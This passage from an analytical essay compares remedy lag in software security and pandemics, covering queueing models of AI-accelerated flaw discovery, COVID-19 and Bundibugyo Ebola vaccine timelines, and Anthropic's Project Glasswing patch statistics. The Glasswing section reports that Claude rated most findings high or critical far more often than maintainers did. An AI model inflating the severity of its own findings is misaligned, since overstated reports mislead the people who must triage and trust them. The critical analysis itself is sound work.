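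The assumption that flaws run out is harder to defend. Lohn and Jackson model the rate of discovery as C/t^α, where t is the time spent searching and a larger α means the rate falls faster. If α is 2, a search finding ten flaws a week at the end of its first week will find at most ten more. If α is 0.4, it will find about 160 more by the end of the first year and keep finding them. Simple automated testing had α values between 2 and 4. People competing for rewards had a collective value of about 0.4 and showed no sign of running out of flaws. Anderson's K/t is the borderline case, with α equal to 1.

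Lohn and Jackson concluded that creative search tools could work against defenders by continually finding flaws for them to manage. They preferred fast tools for use before a program goes on sale, since these would leave few flaws for attackers.

The model of finite flaws also leaves out the time repair takes. A flaw is in effect fixed as soon as a defender finds it, and Garfinkel and Dafoe note that everything happens in a single round. They suspected that extra rounds would not usually change the pattern, but had not explored this in depth. Slow repair can change the end point, though. Suppose that defenders fix only 80% of the flaws they find before attackers use them. The balance still shifts towards defence as effort rises, but in the program with ten flaws, attackers can use two even after both sides have found them all. Closing those two takes faster repair, since more searching won't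 help.

### Flaws that keep arriving

Programmers add new flaws all the time, and several 2026 papers model these flaws using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. The flaws are the customers, repair is the service, and the length of the queue is the number of flaws still open. The AI scenarios below all use invented rates, so their results follow from assumptions and don't measure what AI has done.

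*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models software flaws as a queue. A flaw sits unnoticed in a program, joins the queue when somebody finds it, and leaves when somebody repairs it. The backlog stays under control only while usable findings arrive more slowly than the team can fix them. If a team receives four a week and can fix ten, the queue grows once AI makes discovery more than two and a half times as fast. Faghani also assumes that an overloaded team gets worse at choosing which flaws to fix first.

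The overload need not last, because once faster searching has found the old flaws, the team can receive no more than programmers add. But clearing the backlog may still be slow. Suppose a program has 1,000 hidden flaws, its team can fix ten a week, and its programmers add five a week. If AI finds all the old flaws at once, the backlog shrinks by only five a week and takes almost four years to clear. Attackers with the same AI could find the same flaws in the first week.

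Faghani simulated 260 connected systems with discovery up to ten times as fast as normal. In one run, with an eightfold speed-up and a network built around a few hubs, doubling repair capacity left a weighted measure of compromised systems at 0.66, while weakening the links between systems by 60% left it at 0.83. Doing both brought it to 0.62. Faghani's abstract recommends weakening links over faster repair in networks of this kind, but faster repair did better in this run.

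*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws as a queue, which a flaw leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it first. The paper starts with five new flaws per unit of time and enough defensive capacity to patch 2.5. It then speeds things up fourfold, counting the arrival of new flaws as part of the attackers' side.

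| | New flaws per unit of time | Exploits per unit of time | Share of flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.06 | 41% |
| AI on both sides | 20 | 8.24 | 41% |
| AI for attackers only | 20 | 13.23 | 66% |

In the doubling model, AI on both sides is neutral in that the usual number of open flaws doesn't change and each flaw is as likely to end in an exploit as before. But each month brings four times as many flaws, and so four times as many exploits. Lohn similarly argues that even if AI helps defenders more in each encounter, a higher rate of attacks can still produce more successful ones. Whether equal acceleration is neutral therefore depends partly on whether one counts harm per flaw or per month.

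The reported figures look too low. If five flaws arrive and defenders can patch at most 2.5, then at least 2.5 must end in exploits once the queue has settled. The same reasoning gives minimums of 10 and 17.5 in the other two cases, and all three reported figures are lower. Correcting them doesn't change their order. The paper's introduction suggests that equal acceleration can make exploits rise faster than the speed-up, but in the worked example they rise fourfold, the same as the speed-up.

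Yun and colleagues tested the queue model against records of more than 4,000 flaws in open-source projects. A more elaborate version of the model closely reproduced the number of open flaws, and very long delays were common in the records. The AI scenarios came from a simpler version that leaves out such delays.

Long delays matter a great deal when harm compounds. If harm doubles every 10 days and every remedy takes 60 days, the harm multiplies by 64. If half of all remedies take 30 days and the other half take 90, the average delay is still 60 days, but the harm multiplies by 8 in the quick cases and 512 in the slow ones, an average of 260.

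*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws that attract attackers, who attract others until a defender finds and patches the flaw. The average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than defenders find flaws and more slowly than flaws get through the patching queue. Otherwise, the rare flaws that stay open for a very long time attract so many attackers that the average is infinite.

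At the starting values, the crowd of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, while defenders find flaws at a rate of 0.25 and clear them from the queue at 0.20. The average flaw is exploited 34 times. Cosandal and colleagues then doubled the speed at which attackers arrive and attract others, and the speed at which defenders find and patch flaws. The rate of clearing the queue rose sixfold, to 1.20, because the team had far more spare capacity. But the rate of discovery only doubled, to 0.50, while the crowd's growth rate rose to 0.55. The crowd was now growing faster than defenders found flaws, so the average number of exploits became unbounded.

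The infinity comes from the model, since real attackers run out of victims. Cosandal and colleagues also studied a version in which attackers lose interest over time. The more serious weakness is that the result depends on their choice to hold two rates constant, the rate at which new flaws appear and the rate at which each attacker finishes and leaves. If attackers had also finished twice as fast, the same formula would give about 7 exploits per flaw, a large improvement for defenders. If new flaws had appeared twice as fast as well, it would give 34 again, because doubling every rate changes only how fast everything happens.

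So the same doubling of AI speed can make defenders much safer, leave their security unchanged, or overwhelm them. Cosandal and colleagues conclude that security depends on "the relative time scales of attack, discovery, and patching". They also find that a defender with a fixed budget should divide it so that it finds flaws exactly as fast as it clears them from the queue, since extra spending on the faster step mostly adds waiting time at the slower one.

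## Pathogens and vaccines

Vaccines have several steps that take a fixed amount of time, which can leave defenders worse off when everything else speeds up. The COVID-19 pandemic is the best case for identifying these steps because governments and companies spent huge sums trying to hurry every step.

### The remedy chain for COVID-19

The first known COVID-19 patients fell ill in Wuhan in December 2019, and the World Health Organization learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia there on 31 December. Eleven days later scientists published the virus's genome, which allowed vaccine designers anywhere to start work.

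| Date | Step | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists publish the genome | 0 |
| 13 January 2020 | Moderna and US government scientists settle on a design | 2 |
| 16 March 2020 | The first volunteer receives a dose | 65 |
| 27 July 2020 | Trials with tens of thousands of volunteers begin | 198 |
| 9 November 2020 | Pfizer and BioNTech report that their vaccine works | 303 |
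| 2 December 2020 | Britain authorises the Pfizer vaccine | 326 |
| 8 December 2020 | First dose outside a trial | 332 |
| 8 December 2021 | Full vaccination reaches 68.8% of people in high-income countries and 3.57% in low-income countries | 697 |

The coverage figures in the last row come from *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022). Designing the vaccine took two days, and the first public dose came 330 days later. The two days understate the work, because the scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and already knew which part of the virus a vaccine should imitate. Still, the design was ready by the middle of January 2020.

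The later steps also went unusually fast. Companies overlapped trial phases that normally run one after another, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine had failed its trial, the money spent on its doses would have been wasted.

Delivery was the most uneven step. COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to cover 20% of people in poorer countries by the end of 2021, but many of those countries fell short. Watson and colleagues blame short supply, made worse by some countries taking a larger share of the world's doses, manufacturers failing to meet their contracts with COVAX, and doses arriving late or close to expiry. Some people also didn't want the vaccine.

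The Covid-19 vaccine rollout partly supports Dario Amodei's warning that defence against a virus would take years. Rich countries took 23 months after the virus's genome was published to fully vaccinate about two-thirds of their people, though they protected health workers and older people much sooner. Low-income countries had hardly started vaccinating by then.

### Which steps AI could shorten

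If AI had designed the Covid-19 vaccine instantly, the first public dose would have come on 6 December 2020 instead of 8 December. AI could save more time in trial planning by helping to draft protocols, predicting where infections are about to rise so that trials produce results sooner, and assembling the files for regulators.

The trial is harder to speed up. Volunteers for the Pfizer vaccine received two doses 21 days apart, and the US Food and Drug Administration wanted at least half of them to have two months of safety follow-up after the second dose. Computers cannot shorten these two waits, which total about 81 days.

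Researchers also had to wait for volunteers to catch the disease. Pfizer's final analysis rested on 170 cases of COVID-19 among about 44,000 people, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group. A larger trial collects cases sooner, so money can shorten this wait. If researchers know what level of antibodies protects people, they can measure antibodies within weeks instead of counting infections. AI might help find such a marker of protection, but the search needs data on vaccinated people who were later exposed to the virus.

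One COVID-19 vaccine, SKYCovione, came largely from computational protein design. Scientists at the University of Washington designed its core particle on a computer, and South Korea approved the vaccine in June 2022, some 900 days after the virus's genome was published. It had a smaller budget than the front-runners and started later, so comparing its timeline with theirs isn't quite fair. But even with a computer-designed particle, it still had to go through the other steps of vaccine development.

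AI might help a factory run better, but somebody still has to build the factory, keep the doses cold, staff the clinics and persuade people to come. In a natural pandemic, where AI doesn't speed up the spread, every day it cuts from developing and delivering a vaccine is a clear gain. But it can cut far fewer days than the speed of vaccine design suggests.

### Deaths before and after the first dose

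Watson and colleagues estimated how many deaths COVID-19 vaccines prevented in their first year, from 8 December 2020 to 8 December 2021. They fitted a transmission model to death figures from 185 countries and territories, excluding China, and then ran it again without vaccines. They did this with both officially reported COVID-19 deaths and excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes above the number expected in a normal year. Excess deaths include people who died without a test or a death certificate.

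Subtracting their totals from one another also gives the deaths before the first dose:

| | Reported deaths | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Died before the first public dose | 1.8 million | 6.4 million |
| Died in the year after it | 3.7 million | 11.6 million |
| Deaths averted in that year | 14.4 million | 19.8 million |

On either count, roughly twice as many people died in the year after the first vaccine dose as in all the months before it. An effective vaccine existed throughout that year, but it had not reached most of the people at risk.

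Better vaccine sharing alone would have prevented only some of these deaths. Watson and colleagues estimate that about 600,000 more people, a third of them in low-income countries, would have lived if every country had met WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its people by the end of 2021. That is about one in twenty of the year's excess deaths. The model scales up each country's actual campaign, so many of the extra doses would still have arrived after the worst waves.

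Small delays mattered more where a wave was under way. In Rio de Janeiro, 28,215 people had already died when vaccination began. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths*, a modelling study of the city's campaign, estimates that starting ten days earlier and vaccinating about 25% faster could have averted about 15,000 later deaths. With a thirty-day lead, the estimate rises to about 32,000, or 45% of the deaths after vaccination began.

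In 2025, John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues estimated that the vaccines had averted 2.5 million deaths up to October 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. HealthDay (2025) reported this as one death averted for every 5,400 doses. About 90% of the people saved were 60 or older. The Washington Times (2025) noted that the total was about 17 million below earlier reports, even though it covers nearly three more years.

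Ioannidis and colleagues estimated how many vaccinated people in each age group would have caught the virus, how likely they were to die of it and how well the vaccine protected them. Watson and colleagues simulated the epidemic, so their total also includes deaths averted among people who were never exposed because others were vaccinated. That difference explains only part of the gap between the estimates. Watson and colleagues attributed 15.5 million of their 19.8 million averted deaths to direct protection of the vaccinated, so leaving out indirect protection would still put their total some 13 million above Ioannidis and colleagues' estimate.

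Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the teams' different assumptions about the risk of death and about what would have happened without vaccines. Watson and colleagues kept each country's contacts and restrictions at their actual levels, but many countries reopened because they had vaccines. Without them, governments would have kept some restrictions and frightened people would have stayed at home. Watson and colleagues chose not to guess at these changes, and say that their estimate depends heavily on this choice. Their figure is best read as the deaths that would have followed if countries had reopened on the same schedule with nobody vaccinated.

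Other estimates don't settle the matter. CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* describes a study of 141 countries whose eight-month total nearly equals the global total of 2.5 million that Ioannidis and colleagues reached for almost four years. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* found more than 1.5 million deaths averted in just 12 countries by November 2021. Both suggest that 2.5 million is too low, but neither comes close to 20 million. By any of these estimates, the vaccines were a great success as protection, but they came too late for millions of people.

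### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development, set a goal of having a new vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The G7 and G20 governments support this goal, which would cut the wait for a vaccine by more than two-thirds compared with COVID-19.

Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimated what meeting the 100-day target would have achieved during the COVID-19 pandemic. They used a model fitted to excess deaths in 180 countries, again excluding China, and started vaccination in every country 232 days earlier. In this scenario, the first doses went out on 20 April 2020, 100 days after the genome was published, and each country's campaign ran at its historical pace.

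Because governments with vaccines might have reopened sooner, Barnsley and colleagues modelled three scenarios for restrictions. They also modelled adding enough factories to prevent shortages and enough health workers and transport for every country to reach 40% coverage in the first year. The table shows deaths averted by the end of 2021, in millions, beyond those the real campaign averted.

| | Restrictions as in reality | Lifted gradually, schools first | Lifted within two months of reaching a coverage target |
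|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine by day 100 | 8.33 | 7.12 | 5.76 |
| The same, with more factories and stronger health systems | 11.01 | 10.30 | 9.20 |

The first figure is 57% of all excess deaths up to the end of 2021, or about 36,000 deaths for each day saved. Lower-middle-income countries account for 4.80 million of these deaths and high-income countries for 1.33 million, because the latter had mostly vaccinated before the deadliest wave reached them. In the last column, some of the benefit comes from lifting restrictions earlier instead of preventing more deaths, with restrictions ending on average 70 days sooner in each country if the vaccine is the only change. Barnsley and colleagues think the 11 million figure is unlikely in practice, since countries with so much vaccine would surely have reopened earlier.

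CEPI funded the study, although the researchers say they designed it independently. The main weakness is that the model assumes the supply of doses companies built up during 2020 would have existed by April, and counts time only from when the genome was available, which leaves out any weeks in which the virus spread unnoticed. It also leaves open how the virus would have evolved in a population that acquired immunity earlier.

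A trial is also hard to fit into the 100 days. The dose interval and safety follow-up that regulators required in 2020 would take 81 days, leaving 19 for design, manufacture, early trials and recruiting volunteers. A vaccine could meet the deadline only if regulators accepted less evidence than they did in 2020, or if much of the evidence already existed. The mission's planners are aiming to have much of the evidence in advance. Barnsley and colleagues list what this needs, including libraries of vaccines prepared in advance, standing networks of trial sites and quicker ways to find immune markers.

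### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

The mission faced a severe test from 15 May 2026, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus, which scientists had first identified in 2007. There was a licensed vaccine, Ervebo, against the related Zaire virus, but none against Bundibugyo.

*100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) is CEPI's own account of the response. Twelve days passed between the first reports to WHO and the declaration of an international emergency, compared with 138 days in the West African epidemic of 2014–16. CEPI signed its first vaccine contracts within two weeks. The Serum Institute of India made enough of the active ingredient for the first trials of an Oxford University vaccine in 14 days. The first volunteers received experimental doses 80 days after the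 first reported case, less than half the time it took in West Africa.

The later steps were still under way at day 100, when no Bundibugyo vaccine had approval. The epidemic kept growing during the trials. The latest count below comes from WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and the other two come from earlier bulletins in the same series.

| Date | Confirmed cases | Confirmed deaths | Where the vaccines stood |
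|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 | Small safety trials |
| 6 October | 8,728 | 4,205 | Large trial in preparation |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | First Bundibugyo-specific vaccine has just entered the large trial |

The large trial, named Tumaini, began in October with Ervebo, in case it also protects against the Bundibugyo virus. Researchers added the Oxford vaccine on 30 November, according to Epicentre's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). That was 199 days after the government declared the outbreak, and nearly 6,000 people had died by then.

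The outbreak caused about 35 confirmed deaths a day between late August and early December, with little change between the first half of that period and the second. If that rate holds, each further month before a vaccine works will add roughly a thousand confirmed deaths.

The 80-day figure also makes the response look faster than it was, because the count began when somebody reported a case. allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) reports that the first infections probably came well before the declaration, though how long before is in dispute. Better vaccine design would not shorten that delay.

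The Tumaini trial also depends on surveillance, because it vaccinates the contacts of confirmed patients and health workers first have to find those contacts. WHO wants health workers to follow up 95% of contacts each week, but in the eight weeks to early December they managed between 79% and 84%. Lurie and Kelland say that surveillance and contact tracing are far too weak to support an effective vaccine rollout. They add that designing vaccines faster won't help unless factories are ready to produce the doses and trials are ready to start.

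Raising money also takes time. In August, CEPI needed US$128 million in emergency funding to keep the Bundibugyo programme on schedule. In September, Norway and Britain together pledged up to US$240 million for CEPI's 2027–2031 plan, which covers every epidemic threat, and Ethiopia promised to continue its support (CEPI, 2026). A vaccine against the Bundibugyo virus could have gone through early trials at any time after 2007, but the virus had caused only two earlier recorded outbreaks, both in poor countries, and few people were willing to pay. Steve Ahuka-Mundeke, who manages the Congolese response, told Epicentre that for years the country had a vaccine for Zaire Ebola "but nothing for Bundibugyo".

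CEPI's defenders can fairly say that the early steps went faster than ever and that CEPI has never claimed its mission was finished. Its partners are now trying to start the last steps early as well. CEPI's *Roadmap to accelerate access to Bundibugyo virus vaccines published* (2026) calls for work on regulation, legal liability, financing and community engagement to run alongside the trials, so that these don't delay a successful vaccine.

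### Influenza in 2009, and HIV

The vaccine for the 2009 influenza pandemic arrived in about half the time that COVID-19 vaccines took, but it did much less good. American scientists identified the new strain in mid-April. Designing the vaccine was close to routine because manufacturers make a new influenza vaccine every year. The US regulator licensed it on 15 September, and the first Americans received doses on 5 October, less than six months after scientists identified the strain.

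The autumn wave of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic peaked in the United States in late October, when vaccine doses were still scarce. In a 2013 study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Borse and colleagues estimated that vaccination prevented between 200 and 500 deaths, in a pandemic that killed about 12,500 Americans. The number was small partly because the virus was mild compared with COVID-19. The proportion was also small, because most people who caught the virus that autumn did so before they could get a dose.

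COVID-19 vaccines took nearly twice as long, yet most of the world was still uninfected when they arrived. The difference was largely due to the restrictions of 2020, which slowed the virus, lengthening the time-to-harm and leaving more people for the vaccines to protect.

Scientists have not managed to design an effective vaccine against HIV, one of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples, more than forty years after identifying the virus in 1983. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. AIDS has killed over 40 million people.

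Researchers have tried repeatedly to make an HIV vaccine. In 2009, a trial with about 16,000 volunteers in Thailand reported 31% fewer infections among the vaccinated, but a follow-up trial in South Africa ended early in 2020 because the vaccine didn't work. HIV mutates quickly and hides inside immune cells. Almost nobody clears it naturally, so vaccine designers have almost no examples of a successful immune response to copy. AI-assisted design could matter far more for HIV than it did for COVID-19, but each promising candidate would still need a trial lasting years, because few volunteers catch HIV in any given year.

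From 1996, combinations of drugs turned HIV from a usually fatal infection into a manageable one for people who could get them. The drugs don't remove HIV from the body, and they reached most patients in Africa years after patients in rich countries. In a 2024 trial of the preventive drug lenacapavir, none of the 2,134 young women who received an injection every six months caught the virus. HIV complicates both sides of the defensive symmetry argument, because scientists couldn't make a vaccine but did find a different remedy about thirteen years after identifying the virus.

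### Defences that work against any virus

The best answer to pessimism about how long remedies take is that defenders can act before there is a vaccine. Keeping people apart works from the first day and requires knowing only how the virus spreads.

Acting early against a pathogen can save many lives. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* modelled England's first lockdown and estimated that about 46,000 people died by 1 June 2020. Locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths to about 12,000, and two weeks earlier to about 3,000. Each earlier week removes about three-quarters of the deaths, which matches a harm that doubles every three and a half days. On these figures, locking down a week earlier in March would have helped England more than any speeding-up of vaccine design could have.

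Lockdowns are expensive, however, and stop protecting people when they end. Masks are cheaper, but their effect is smaller and more disputed. In Bangladesh, Jason Abaluck and colleagues ran a trial in 600 villages, promoting masks in half of them. Mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections confirmed by a blood test fell by about 9%, and by 11% where villagers received surgical masks. Cochrane, which pools medical trials, concluded in a 2023 review that promoting masks probably makes little or no difference to how many people catch such illnesses, though many volunteers in those trials didn't wear them. The trials measure the effect of asking people to wear masks, which is smaller than the effect of wearing them.

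Ventilation and air filters avoid that problem, since people in the room don't have to do anything. They remove airborne particles whatever virus they carry, so a school or hospital can install them years before an outbreak. There are still few trials outside hospitals, and clean air would do little against Ebola, which spreads mainly through contact with body fluids.

Countries can also stockpile vaccines before an outbreak. Gavi's *How a new global mpox vaccine stockpile could help the world respond* (2026) describes an mpox reserve launched this year. Researchers are also studying vaccines that would protect against a whole family of coronaviruses, and *Quantifying the impact of a broadly protective sarbecovirus vaccine* models countries that hold enough of one for 40%, 60% or 80% of eligible people. With a stockpile, design, early testing and most of production are finished before the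 outbreak starts. The doses help only if the next virus belongs to a family that somebody prepared for, and the Bundibugyo outbreak shows how easily a close relative can escape protection. In August, laboratories began testing whether Ervebo might also protect against Bundibugyo.

Surveillance helps against any virus and shortens the first step, which must happen before any of the others can begin. Uganda confirmed cases of the same Bundibugyo virus in May 2026. Its health authorities moved quickly to isolate patients and control the spread, and Gavi's *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026) reported in September that they had ended the outbreak without an approved vaccine. In neighbouring Congo, WHO says that insecurity, too little transport, poor mobile coverage and frightened or displaced communities still hinder contact tracing. Of the 372 deaths newly reported in the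 weeks before WHO's October bulletin, 264 happened outside treatment centres.

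## Software exploits and patches

Software harms ought to be the easiest to stop once somebody understands them, because a patch costs almost nothing to copy, needs no factory or cold storage, and can cross the world in seconds. Shevlane and Dafoe used software as their main example of a field where publishing a weakness often favours defenders. Even so, organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers already use, according to a report from the credit-rating company Moody's described in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, October 2026).

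To fix a software flaw, somebody has to find it, confirm that it is real and matters, write a patch, release it, and install it on every machine that runs the program. A company that sells software does everything except install the patch. In open-source projects, the work falls to maintainers, often unpaid volunteers, whose code thousands of companies may depend on. So far, AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the later steps.

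### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, provides the best record of what happens when software flaws become easy to find. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was then withholding from the public because the model was skilled at breaking into software. The partners searched their own products for flaws, while Anthropic ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported flaws to the maintainers.

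Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports that after a month the project's partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Repairs in the open-source projects went much more slowly. By 22 May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 97 of them, or 6%. By 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 across 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629, or 12%. Anthropic (2026) publishes these counts on a dashboard that follows the flaws through each stage:

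| Stage | Count on 2 November 2026 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude models produced, before any check |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | One of six outside security firms tried to reproduce the flaw |
| Confirmed valid | 6,009 | The firm judged the flaw real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer was unlikely to fix it |
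| Reported | 5,087 | The maintainer has received a report |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainer has replied |
| Patched upstream | 629 | The maintainer has released a fix since the report |

Of the 5,087 reports, only 1,862 went out after a firm's review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and these may include false alarms. About 28,000 candidates remain unreviewed and unreported. Anthropic says human review limits the pace, and some confirmed flaws have not yet been written up.

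Maintainers are a bottleneck too. Several told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some asked it to slow down. They were already dealing with many poor bug reports written with AI. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* blames such backlogs for the closure of bug-reporting schemes, including the one run by cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Faghani modelled this overload as a queue.

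The true number of patches is probably higher than 629. Maintainers often fix a flaw without publishing an advisory or answering the report, and Anthropic then has to use Claude to search for the fix. The count also leaves out flaws that maintainers fixed before the report reached them. Some reports will never lead to a patch because they were false alarms, duplicates or flaws that the maintainer considers harmless, so 12% understates the patch rate for reports that deserved attention. But a patch counts as soon as a maintainer releases it, even if nobody has installed it.

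In May Anthropic gave another reason for the low figure, that maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public and most of that time remained. That reason no longer applies to the first 1,596 reports, whose 90 days ended by 20 August. Even if every patch Anthropic had counted by 2 November fixed one of them, only about 39% would have a fix. The share could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic later found that many reported flaws were duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that removing these lowered three of the November totals below October's.

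Anthropic also said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. That average can include only patched flaws, and 455 of the 530 serious ones were still unpatched at the time.

### Doubts about the Glasswing figures

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was among the first to object. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he wrote in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic had an ordinary reason to withhold the details, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but the figures are still hard to check without them.

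Anthropic keeps a public ledger with a coded fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can later confirm that nobody altered the details. About five months after the project began, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, checked what he could. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixed flaws in the ledger when the dashboard showed 421. More findings had been withdrawn or marked as duplicates (247) than fixed. The ledger had received only two bulk updates, so delay may explain part of the gap, but Garrity also suspected that nobody was checking the ledger carefully.

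Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Similarly, in Anthropic's own May figures, outside reviewers confirmed that about 91% of the flaws Mythos had rated high or critical were real, but that only 62% were that serious. Garrity also cites cURL's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, who received five findings from Mythos and judged one of them to be a real vulnerability.

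Given these objections, the patch rate is probably low both because maintainers are overwhelmed and because they sensibly ignore reports that aren't worth their time. Reviewers confirm most findings, which suggests the reports aren't mostly noise, but a busy volunteer may reasonably leave a minor flaw for next year. If Claude rates almost everything as urgent, the volunteer also has to work out which flaws can wait.

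### Companies that repair their own code

Repair goes much faster when the people who find a flaw also control the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a tool that scans a company's programs and proposes fixes, customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day, compared with about three a day in the open-source projects. Anthropic explains that the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually wait for volunteers and pass through a formal disclosure process. The companies may also have started with the easy flaws, and Anthropic doesn't say how serious the patched flaws were. Still, the difference is so large that the choice of flaws probably doesn't explain all of it.

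Early in 2026, an Anthropic team spent two weeks using Claude Opus 4.6 to search Mozilla's Firefox browser for vulnerabilities. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, report that Mozilla's engineers asked for all the findings in bulk, without waiting for somebody to check each one. The team sent 112 reports, which contained 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. Mozilla fixed most of the problems in Firefox 148, which went to hundreds of millions of users.

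Mozilla then tried an early version of Mythos. Firefox 150, released in April, included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities from that first trial, according to a Mozilla post quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). So within about two months of starting, Mozilla alone had found, confirmed and released fixes for almost three times as many flaws as all the open-source maintainers in Glasswing had patched by late May.

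Unlike most maintainers, Mozilla has paid engineers who know the code, a system for testing changes, and a browser that normally updates itself. The same model wrote reports for volunteers who had none of these things. How much Mythos helped defenders therefore depended mostly on who received the reports.

### What a patch gives away

Publishing a patch also informs attackers, because it tells them that the old version has a flaw while many people are still running it.

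This matters more as attackers get faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published in September 2026, analyzes flaws disclosed and exploited since January 2025. The number of new flaws made public each month doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, and attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports the researchers' view that the increase in exploitation came from attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws, not from a flood of new zero-days. The researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements, but they have not shown this.

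Their averages imply that attackers exploited roughly 96 zero-days in 2025 (about 8 a month) and 88 in the first eight months of 2026 (about 11 a month). Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 31 flaws in 2025 and 53 in the 2026 period that attackers first exploited after disclosure. The monthly rate of these later attacks therefore rose to about two and a half times its 2025 level, while the rate for zero-days rose by about a third.

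An AI agent belonging to the research company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which BeyondTrust disclosed in February. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days and five more groups within seven. They stole data and installed further malicious software. Although the AI's discovery helped defenders, they had less than a week to act on it before the attacks began.

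Open-source projects normally discuss a serious flaw in private until a fix is ready, but this secrecy is also getting harder to keep. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source developer who found that his AI agents could locate a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, before the public patch was available. He thinks open-source projects will have to change how they handle security problems. If he is right, the remedy lag can begin before a patch is written.

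### Mean, median and when the clock starts

Published figures for exploitation and patching times differ in what they average, when the count starts and which flaws they include, though people often quote them side by side as if they were directly comparable.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, estimates that attackers in 2025 began exploiting a flaw seven days, on average, before its patch was released. This measure, the mean time to exploit, was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

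The mean alone doesn't prove that exploitation routinely comes before the patch. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and one flaw 160 days before it. The mean is −7 days, although nine of the ten victims had time to patch. Kutscher's statement that exploitation routinely comes first still seems to be right, because Google's count of zero-days implies, on the figures above, that about three-quarters of the flaws exploited in 2025 were zero-days.

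SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows* quotes a very different figure from Moody's for the same year, an average of 44 days from public disclosure to first exploitation. Disclosure and patch release usually fall close together, so the different starting points can't explain a gap of 51 days. More likely, the two companies track different sets of flaws, and a few old flaws that attackers exploit late can raise an average considerably.

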